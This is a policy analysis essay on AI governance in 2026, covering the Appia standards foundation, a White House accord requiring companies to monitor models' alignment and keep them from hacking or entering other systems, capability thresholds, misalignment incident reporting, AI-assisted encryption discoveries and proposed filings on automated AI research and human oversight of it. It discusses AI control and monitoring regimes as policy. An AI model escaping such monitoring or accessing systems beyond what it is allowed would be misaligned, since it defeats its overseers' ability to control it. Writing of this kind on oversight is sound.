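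On June 17, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, announced the Appia Foundation. Many AI standards are too general for an assessor to mark a product as passing or failing. Appia plans to translate them into criteria that an assessor can check, with one layer covering what is required and another covering how to evaluate it.

Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* illustrates the idea with a hiring tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's systems, and the employer's own staff configure it. If an auditor asks for evidence of compliance with the AI Act, it isn't obvious who should answer. Under Appia's plan, each company would demonstrate compliance only for the part it controls, and companies further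 along the chain could reuse that evidence. This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but a mistake in assessing the language model would also pass to everyone who builds on the model.

The thirteen founding members fall into four groups:

- companies that use AI in their products and operations: Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens
- suppliers of models, platforms and chips: Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI
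- firms that assess AI systems or supply tools for governing them: Nemko and Naaia
- an insurer: Armilla AI

According to the Appia Foundation, its members write the specifications in working groups open to every member, and anyone can use the results for free. Some specifications will refer to international standards that users may have to buy. Passing an Appia assessment does not make a company compliant with the law, because regulators and courts still decide that. But Appia expects that other bodies may adopt some of its specifications as standards, and it had a group working on the AI Act from the start.

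Appia has steering, general and contributor members. The Joint Development Foundation's *Membership Agreement* shows what these classes can mean in practice. It is a template from Appia's host body that another project used for a patent-data format, and Appia may have chosen different terms. The Steering Committee first tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a decision needs the votes of three-quarters of the steering members who attended at least half of the last four meetings, with one vote per company. If eight members qualify, six must agree, so any three can block a decision. General members can join every working group but have no seat on the committee. Contributors can join only the groups the committee opens to them, and cannot take part in decisions that need the three-quarters vote.

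Appia plans to have an advisory board of academics, governments and civil society, but had not formed it when it launched. Clubic objects that some of the main suppliers the AI Act is meant to regulate are helping to write the criteria. The assessors and the insurer also have something to sell once the criteria exist. Appia openly recruits companies by telling them that they can shape the criteria during drafting if they join early, and one founder, Nemko Digital, repeats this point.

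The members want different things, though. Siemens has good reason to demand detailed evidence from the company whose model it buys, and that company would prefer to supply less. This conflict could protect customers fairly well, but it does much less for a rejected job applicant, who has no vote and whose interests may differ from those of both the supplier and the employer.

Companies are also unlikely to use Appia to share forward-looking information. Under the template, nothing a company discloses in a meeting is confidential from the other members, although they need approval to make it public, so OpenAI would be unwise to describe an unreleased model to Google there. But it can share what it has learned about testing. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a good outside evaluation should disclose, including the version tested, the tools the model could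 use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, and the checks on the results. Specifications like these would make evaluations from different companies easier to compare.

OpenAI lists eight other standards efforts and industry bodies that it belongs to or helped found, so many that few civil society groups could follow them all. They include the international AI committee, NIST's consortium and the Frontier Model Forum.

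### The accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control.

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
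2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The accord created no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

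The administration and the companies set the first dates on December 3, as CNA reported.

| Deadline | Milestone |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment and keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
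| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards. This gives the auditors time to learn how the companies work. But auditors who help write the standards will later have to judge their own advice, and those who don't may have little to audit against in January. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single test method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits.

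The monitoring covers training, so it could produce the information about unreleased models that standards writers lack. But the four commitments only require the information to reach the internal team, the auditor and the board committee. None of them requires a company to publish the audit or send it to the government. Officials could still ask for the findings at meetings like the one in December, but the companies could refuse.

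### From one company's policy to a state law

Capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous skill at which a developer promises to add safeguards, are the clearest case of a private practice that became a public standard.

| Date | Document | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company set capability levels, matched safeguards to them, and promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready |
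| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the AI summit in Seoul | Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Signatories must define measurable risk tiers and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable |
| September 2025, in force January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish their thresholds and follow their own frameworks, or face fines |

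The idea went from one company's voluntary policy to an enforceable state law in about 27 months, less time than the EU's standards bodies needed to finish EN 18286. It moved quickly because several developers had already tried it, so legislators didn't have to invent the method and companies could hardly call it unworkable.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU code fully adopts Anthropic's promise to pause. SB 53 does not require a developer to stop when its safeguards are inadequate. The EU code comes closer, but its signatories write the criteria for what counts as acceptable. Governments required companies to have thresholds but let them decide where to set them.

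Laws have begun to shape the companies' documents in turn. OpenAI adapted the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for the most serious risks, into a separate Frontier Governance Framework that addresses specific regulatory duties. Anthropic also published a compliance framework for California alongside its scaling policy. Keeping two documents lets a company make its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where no regulator can enforce them.

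Incident reporting could follow the same path as thresholds. Lehane wrote on September 9 that OpenAI was developing its own framework for reporting serious cases of misalignment, and hoped it would inform federal policy. Five weeks later, NIST and its partner agencies published their incident practices, which also call for companies to report such events. But the agencies had already held their workshop in May, so they may not have taken the idea from OpenAI.

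### When the company changes its mind

A company can drop a voluntary standard whenever it wants. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with a new version that no longer promised to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The new version also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and regular Risk Reports, so the public could learn more about the company's plans even though its commitment to pause was weaker.

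OpenAI had added a similar escape clause when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company deciding alone, but it implies that a voluntary limit will weaken as competition intensifies. Competitors would have less reason to abandon a limit that bound all of them. Lehane reached a similar conclusion for OpenAI when he called for mandatory national rules and complained that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". But he overstated OpenAI's record by listing SB 53 among the laws it had supported, although it had lobbied against the bill. He did acknowledge that OpenAI was now endorsing some other California bills it had previously declined to back, attributing this to the recent jump in capabilities.

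### Who should have the final say

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that had called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, would let developers inform the rules but not write the ones that bind them. It accepts that most of the expertise is inside the laboratories, but argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that companies that might gain from weak oversight should not decide how strong it is. It also claims there that all three of the top laboratories have dropped or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years. The paper doesn't list the cases, though the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI fit the description.

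ARI wants a government agency to have the final authority to set standards and penalise companies that break them. It would also have the government do the first independent checks, because a private market for them does not yet exist. Approved private assessors could take over gradually, with the government keeping the power to step in. The accord instead asks companies to hire private auditors within about three months, before any government has approved them for this work.

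The natural reply is that only developers can write workable standards fast enough. An agency that knows less than the companies may require a test that no longer measures anything, and by the time it corrects the mistake, two more generations of models may be on sale. Lehane argues more modestly that industry standards should complement mandatory rules, and should begin now because Congress may be slow.

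The record supports only part of this reply. Developers' knowledge was indispensable in nearly every case so far, but others have used it to write standards quickly. Independent chairs wrote the EU code in ten months. NIST and its partners published their incident practices five months after the workshop. The accord's signatories gave themselves four months to reach minimum standards, but their text was much thinner. Speed seems to depend less on who writes the text than on whether it has to go through formal votes and legal review.

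A sensible division would have developers propose the test methods, and a public body decide what result is good enough and what happens to a company that falls short. Proposing tests mostly takes engineering knowledge, but the public body would be deciding how much risk the public should bear, which a developer has no special authority to decide. The choice of test can still determine who passes, so the public body would need enough engineers of its own to reject a bad test.

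### What competitors may agree on

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against its harm to competition, but they need little further inquiry to condemn agreements to fix prices or divide markets. The Joint Development Foundation's template therefore bars members from discussing product prices, sales channels, the division of markets or the allocation of customers. It also leaves every member free to develop and sell competing products.

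These limits largely allow shared tests and warnings about vulnerabilities. Agreements about timing, such as the shared standards Lehane wants on when development should slow or stop, are riskier. If six competitors agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat this as an agreement to restrict output, even if they did it for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Trump's signature on the accord wouldn't settle the matter, because antitrust exemptions generally require a statute.

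Companies have more freedom to act together when they lobby for a law, but this protection is limited in standards work. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited people to join a private standards association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The proposal failed by four votes. Many state and local governments routinely adopted the association's code as law, so Allied Tube, one of the steel makers, argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because the association's members had economic incentives to restrain competition and no public authority had appointed them. A developer that packed a working group to keep out a competitor's safety method could face a similar claim. The case helps the public less when all the competitors prefer the same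 weak standard, because a standard can be too weak without restraining competition.

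## The encryption disclosures of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency announced that AI companies had privately told the US government about discoveries affecting the security of encryption now in use. Neither the agency nor the companies have said publicly what the discoveries are. Officials could still recommend a remedy the same day because NIST had published standards for stronger encryption more than two years earlier to guard against a different threat.

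### What the encryption protects

Public-key encryption lets a browser and a bank agree on a secret key even if strangers are recording everything they send. It also produces digital signatures, which show that a website or software update comes from its supposed source. RSA, the best-known method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different hard problem and protects much web traffic and many cryptocurrencies.

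Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could solve both. No quantum computer is large enough yet. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that researchers believe even a quantum computer couldn't solve in a reasonable time.

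Old encryption can put data at risk before anyone can break it, because an adversary can record messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break it. If *x* + *y* > *z*, it is already too late to protect some of the data.

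Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 15 years and needs six years to change its systems. A record it sends just before the change must stay secret until 21 years from now. If its current encryption will last 25 years, the hospital is safe. If a mathematical discovery cuts that to 12 years, even records it sends today will become readable three years too early.

### A standard finished before the threat arrived

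NIST let outsiders propose post-quantum algorithms but made the final decision itself. The NSA had encouraged the development of such algorithms in 2015, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks*. NIST opened a public competition in 2016 and accepted 69 designs. Cryptographers spent years trying to break them, and some succeeded. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate still under review, in about an hour on an ordinary processor.

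NIST chose four post-quantum algorithms in July 2022, as Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reported. Two months later, before the standards were final, the NSA (2022) told operators of classified and military networks what it would require of them. CISA and its partners later advised technology vendors to start preparing from NIST's drafts. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024.

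NIST took eight years to get from competition to standard, more than twice as long as EN 18286 took, but it still finished before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break the encryption being replaced. It could start early because the warning rested on Shor's published result, which anyone with the training could check. Only the date when such a computer would arrive was uncertain. Drafters can't check a developer's private forecast about its next model in the same way.

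But a standard protects people only once it is in use. Past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Counting from August 2024, this one would finish between 2034 and 2044.

NIST published its final timetable on October 27, 2026. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), NIST will deprecate the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030, meaning users may keep them at their own risk, and disallow them under its standards after 2035. Executive Order 14412, signed in June, set earlier dates for the most sensitive federal systems, which need the new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. In its October report, five weeks before the NSA's announcement, NIST called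 on organisations to treat the change as a "current operational priority".

### The discovery that Anthropic published

A different finding, a new way to attack lattice cryptography, became public first. Anthropic's researchers discovered it in November while working with an unreleased version of Claude. Lattice cryptography hides information in grids of points with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use it.

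Some cryptographers learned of the result around a workshop at MIT in mid-November. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reported that on November 29 an Anthropic engineer drew attention to a new body called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, and that hours later a workshop organiser changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". Rumours were already spreading that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, the version that protects much online banking. Elon Musk repeated them, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claim. In September an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge in about ten days on thousands of chips, but a 2,048-bit number is vastly harder to factor.

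Anthropic published its papers on November 30, after sharing drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government. The attack needs an impossibly large quantum computer. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, who said that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short. That number has about 300 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* reports that the attack would also be far slower than ones cryptographers already knew. Anthropic claimed only that the result lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with a regular structure.

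IBM developed the algorithms behind both standards, so Lyubashevsky had a stake in the review group's assessment. But he was one of 21 cryptographers in the group, the paper was public, and any of their rivals could check the argument. This makes their assessment much easier to trust than one based on secret evidence.

### December 2 and 3

On December 2, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). It also released a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

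Late that evening, eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's advice. The full text in Google's *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* is two sentences long and doesn't mention any discovery. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, went further in a post on X. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote, adding that he couldn't give all the details yet.

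On December 3, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged companies to keep to its timetable, which sets deadlines of 2031 for the highest priorities and 2035 for the rest. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use (Smout, *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). The same day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed or denied this (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

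The disclosures have sped up plans less than the language suggests. The federal dates still come from the June order, and the NCSC considers its own dates sufficient. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from January 1, 2027, but that deadline predates the warning. The clearest change is at Cloudflare, which moved its target for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*.

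### Two government statements on one day

| | NSA alone | NSA, CISA and National Cyber Director |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing | Recent advances in AI |
| Assessment | "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use |
| Stated basis | Disclosures by AI companies | The agencies' assessment, "in consultation with these technology companies" |
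| Advice | Accelerate immediately, for classified and military networks | Upgrade as soon as possible |

Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*. But Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro, in *Confused by warnings?*, that the statements were "answering different questions". He took the joint statement to be about attacks possible today, and the NSA's warning to be about data that adversaries are already collecting to read later.

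His reading is probably right. In the hospital example, a discovery that cut the time until the encryption fails from 25 years to 12 would be a significant threat to the hospital's records, but not an immediate one. The NSA also protects secrets that must last for decades, so it has reason to worry sooner than most businesses.

The agencies' joint wording was also narrower than some reports suggested. IBTimes UK wrote that officials had called the danger neither immediate nor widespread, but the agencies denied only that it was both. Their wording allows for an immediate threat to a few systems or a slower one to many. They may not have intended this distinction, but readers had no evidence except the wording.

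### What outsiders can and cannot establish

The NSA's guidance gives few clues about which encryption is affected. The agency tells operators to find and remove several methods that the government hasn't approved, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but it doesn't say that anyone has broken them. It may have listed several methods partly to avoid singling one out. It accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where an upgrade isn't yet possible, so it presumably doesn't expect RSA of that size to fail soon. Prince advised people to treat everything that uses RSA or elliptic curves as affected. He may know more than he can reveal, or he may just be recommending the safe course.

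Press reports fill some of the gaps. According to Faisal, the Financial Times attributed the warning to unpublished breakthroughs by OpenAI and Anthropic. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) reports that the newspaper's sources saw no urgent risk to RSA-2048. Cornelißen's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026) relays American reports that the NSA had spent months running its own AI-assisted tests of encryption standards and keeps the results secret.

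| Question | Established | Reported, unconfirmed | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Some algorithms in current use | RSA-2048 is in no urgent danger | The algorithm, and how far the discovery weakens it |
| Which companies? | More than one | OpenAI and Anthropic | Whether they found the same weakness |
| By what route? | The companies told the government privately | The NSA asked for a research pause weeks before its warning | Which office heard first, and when |
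| Who checked? | A senior NCSC official calls the discovery valid | The NSA runs AI-assisted tests of its own | Whether anyone outside the companies reproduced the result |

If the report of the research pause is accurate, the NSA probably knew of at least one discovery by November. It could also have been reacting to its own tests. There is no public sign that the companies used an existing channel such as the testing agreements, and California's duty to report incidents wouldn't obviously cover a mathematical discovery.

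Unusually, though, the government was well placed to check what developers told it. The NSA employs many cryptographers, whereas NIST's centre for testing AI models has a very small budget. Whitehouse's remark comes closest to confirmation from a named outsider, but he didn't say whether his staff had repeated the work or relied on their American colleagues.

The public has a particular reason to want a second opinion, because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays secret. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened suspicions that the agency had planted a back door in a random-number generator that NIST had made a standard. NIST later withdrew the generator. Nobody has produced evidence of anything similar in this case, and an agency that wanted to exploit weak encryption would be unlikely to tell people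 to abandon it.

### Who heard first

Sabah reports that Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle received briefings and asked the government for more detail. The joint statement's eight signatories were these six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Starting with the six was practical because they run the browsers, phones and cloud services through which most people use encryption. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, while ITPro cites a report that only 27 per cent of companies are on course to upgrade in time. A few large firms can evidently protect a lot of traffic even when most organisations are behind schedule.

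Smaller organisations need the details too. A hospital or water company with old equipment has to decide which system to replace first, and could decide better if it knew which algorithm was weaker. Instead it has general advice to upgrade everything and isolate what it can't fix.

Early knowledge is also worth money. Cybersecurity shares rose after the warnings and cryptocurrency prices swung sharply, according to Sabah. Metz reported in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price had risen 15 per cent during the earlier rumours. There is no evidence that anyone traded on a briefing, but the public doesn't know how many people at these companies learned of the discovery or what rules they had to follow.

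It would be hard to call any of this regulatory capture. The companies endorsed standards that NIST had chosen in an open competition, and the guidance left those standards unchanged. Some of the signatories will sell the upgrades, which gives them a motive to distort the advice but isn't evidence that they did.

### How long a discovery like this can stay secret

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, by which time a repair should be available. This works badly for encryption, where the repair can take a decade. Publishing the method after 90 days would expose everyone who hadn't finished the repair, but keeping it secret for ten years seems unrealistic. Thieves could steal it from a laboratory, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out, or another developer could find it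 independently. Every competent attacker also knows from the government's warning that there is something to look for.

The pause in research that was reportedly requested would limit how many people know the method and might delay further discoveries. But it could also slow the search for flaws in the replacements, which defenders need to find before attackers do. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, argued for that search when discussing Anthropic's lattice paper in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). He said people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because the only reason to trust it is that it has survived such attacks. A pause at two American companies would also not stop researchers elsewhere.

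A serious flaw in the new standards would be harder to handle, because there might be no finished alternative to recommend. One of the two signature standards from 2024 doesn't use lattices, so Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, slightly overstated the problem when he told The Straits Times that lattice methods had "no obvious replacement". ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* notes that in 2025 NIST chose HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for agreeing on keys. At the time, NIST expected standardising HQC to take about two years. Until then, organisations can use hybrids, which combine an older method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. Hybrids need more computing power, but NIST allows them in its October report and the review group recommends them.

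## Proposals for regular reports on where development is heading

The companies behind the encryption discoveries told the government privately, though no known rule required them to. Several proposals from 2026 would instead have developers report regularly, mostly on how much of AI development is now done by AI. If AI takes over most of that work, models could improve faster and standards could go out of date sooner. The extreme case, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with little human involvement, is called recursive self-improvement.

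### Quarterly filings on automated research

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the most detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, after the year's hacking incidents. The law would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would file a confidential quarterly report on how far it had automated its research. A developer that discovered a material change between reports would have four business days to file a notice.

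The design comes from US securities law, under which listed companies file a quarterly report (form 10-Q) and a prompt notice of important events (form 8-K). ARI wants outsiders to be able to audit the main figures, such as the share of computing power that goes to AI systems working autonomously. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had done, but only as a supplement.

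Each filing would also report what share of the AI's autonomous output a person had examined, and whether the company's oversight met a set test. The test would cover whether people can step in before the output goes into wider research, whether supervisors have enough time and information to judge it, and whether the review procedures keep people in control of the decisions.

A federal regulator, perhaps in the Commerce Department, would read the filings. The public would see an annual report combining the companies' figures, along with summaries of each company's filings on safety, evaluation and oversight. The regulator could send its own examiners or hire accredited private ones to check a filing. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

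The same law would have the government set and periodically review minimum safety standards for developers. Examiners could use what they learned from the filings to inform the next review. The draft federal reporting rule of 2024 had no similar step.

The filings wouldn't forecast what the next model can do. ARI wants standards to rest on measured capabilities and conduct, "not hypothetical or supposed capabilities". Even without forecasts, automation may be an early sign of faster progress, though not a certain one. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely such an acceleration was. ARI treats the disagreement as a reason to collect the data, because the companies now hold the evidence that could settle it.

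### A sample filing

Anthropic has published enough to fill in part of such a report. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its products and tools in May.

| Item | Entry | What an auditor would need to check |
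|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power used for autonomous research | No public figure found | Logs of every job, and whether a person or an AI agent started it |
| Share of output that a person examined | No public figure found | Review records, including the time spent on each item |
| Quality of oversight | Anthropic says people supervise the work that Claude leads | How much output each supervisor handles, and how often one stops the work |
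| Company's estimate of AI-led research | 26% in August, under 1% in February | What "led" means, and how the company chose and weighted the tasks |
| Company's estimate of AI-written code | Over 80% in May | Code records, and how much people rewrote |

The 26 per cent figure would count only as a supplement, and the entries that matter most to ARI would be blank or vague.

Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind the 26 per cent. An auditor could pick 200 tasks at random and have human researchers and another company's model rate them without seeing Anthropic's ratings. If they found that Claude led only 15 per cent, the published level would be too high, but the rise since February could still be real. To check the rise, the auditor would need to have a sample of February's tasks rated in the same way. The share could also have risen because the mix of work changed. A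 company that starts running thousands of small automated experiments raises the AI's share of tasks without giving it any more of the important decisions.

The four-day notice period could matter when automation increases this fast. Suppose the regulator counts a rise of ten percentage points since the last filing as material, and staff discover one on Monday, August 10. The company must give notice by Friday, August 14, almost seven weeks before the quarter ends. But the period starts at discovery, so a company that measured automation only at the end of each quarter would not have to give notice until then. The regulator would therefore have to define "material" and set how often companies measure automation.

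### OpenAI's blueprint and its critic

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) would give the government less power. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the law would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for whatever reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

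OpenAI accepts that officials may learn too little about how capabilities develop from tests tied to releases. Its blueprint therefore proposes that developers share measurements of recursive self-improvement with CAISI, and that CAISI-certified assessors periodically check these measurements and review highly capable models in internal use. The blueprint does not specify the metrics or the schedule. CAISI would work out the methods with developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners.

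*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) is a provision-by-provision critique written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan argues that a "mandatory" evaluation that can't stop a release is closer to advice. Publishing the findings might embarrass a company, and a court might later make it pay for severe harm, but neither would undo a catastrophe. Developers may also release a model if CAISI misses the deadline for testing it, so the requirement is weakest when CAISI is busiest. If five developers submitted models in one month and CAISI could test only two, the other three could be released untested without breaking any rule. Khan suggests extending a missed deadline for a limited time instead of granting automatic permission.

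OpenAI's reason is that it doesn't want one institution to be the only gatekeeper, and Khan accepts this concern as legitimate. If a company had to wait indefinitely for CAISI, a hostile or underfunded agency could block its model by doing nothing. A fixed extension would address most of this concern and still give the testers more time.

They also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress can remove state laws in a day, while the methods for measuring self-improvement and loss of control don't exist yet, so California's law could disappear before anything that worked had replaced it. OpenAI says the comprehensive federal framework should be "in place" first, which would prevent that gap only if "in place" means working rather than just enacted. ARI would let a company satisfy a state requirement by following federal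 law only where the federal duty covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. It would also let states set stricter rules.

Khan's most important point is that if developers help design the test for self-improvement and also supply the data, they will have a large say in what counts as dangerous, even if CAISI is formally the author. This route to information capture would be hard to see because the statute itself could look neutral. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, and leaving the final text to the public body.

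### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. He also called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress and for global cooperation, but embedding evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to on its own. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment.

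An evaluator who works inside a company could notice things that a quarterly filing would not include, such as a surprising result halfway through training. With enough access, the evaluator could also compare the forecast the company gives officials with the one its managers use when they order chips. That would be one of the few ways to test whether a forecast is honest before the outcome is known.

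ARI proposes a government version, a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. To keep the examiners independent, ARI would rotate them and restrict their moves to and from the companies they examine. The regulator would run a fund, financed by the developers, to pay private examiners.

As of early December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced that embedded evaluators had started work or said what they would be allowed to see. The White House accord, signed 17 days after Amodei's essay, commits companies to using an outside auditor, but the auditor doesn't have to be embedded.

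A draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress takes the idea further. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and report within 72 hours any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock, who writes on AI law. Bullock credited the draft with employing auditors on a continuing basis and giving them better access to information than a rival bill, though he thought the access provision still needed work. Standards committees would gain more from the evaluators' routine findings than from the 72-hour warnings, if someone passed those findings on.

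### How good the forecasts have been

Even with good data on the present, someone writing a standard for 2029 has to guess how a trend will continue. Anthropic's two figures show the share of research led by AI growing by about 25 percentage points in six months. If it grows by the same amount again, it will reach about 51 per cent by February 2027. If it grows by the same factor again, it will exceed 600 per cent, which is impossible. The growth must slow at some point, but two figures aren't enough to predict when.

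Outside forecasters have often underestimated AI. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well the best model would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecast was 12.7 per cent and the result was 50.3 per cent, he reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). But progress was slower than forecast on a test of whether models could resist deliberately misleading images. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave 2.3 per cent. An AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

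A committee could respond by assuming that progress will be faster than the experts predict. That would have worked on these mathematics questions, but not on the one about misleading images, and it would fail badly if progress slowed down.

Although developers have better data, they have published few dated forecasts that can be scored, and they have reasons to skew them. High forecasts attract investors and staff, while low ones help a company stay below a threshold or avoid alarming regulators. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 of the 8-K notices that mentioned AI and found that around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. ARI's notice of material changes is modelled on the 8-K.

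ARI's reports might be less optimistic because they would be confidential and so have no advertising value. But companies would have some reason to understate changes, because ARI would let the regulator tighten a company's reporting duties based on what an examination found, even though the company can't be punished for a truthful filing. A regulator could look for understatement by comparing the filing with what the company tells investors. If the company tells investors that AI will soon run most of the research but tells the regulator that little has changed, it should have to explain the difference.

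### Standards that don't depend on one forecast

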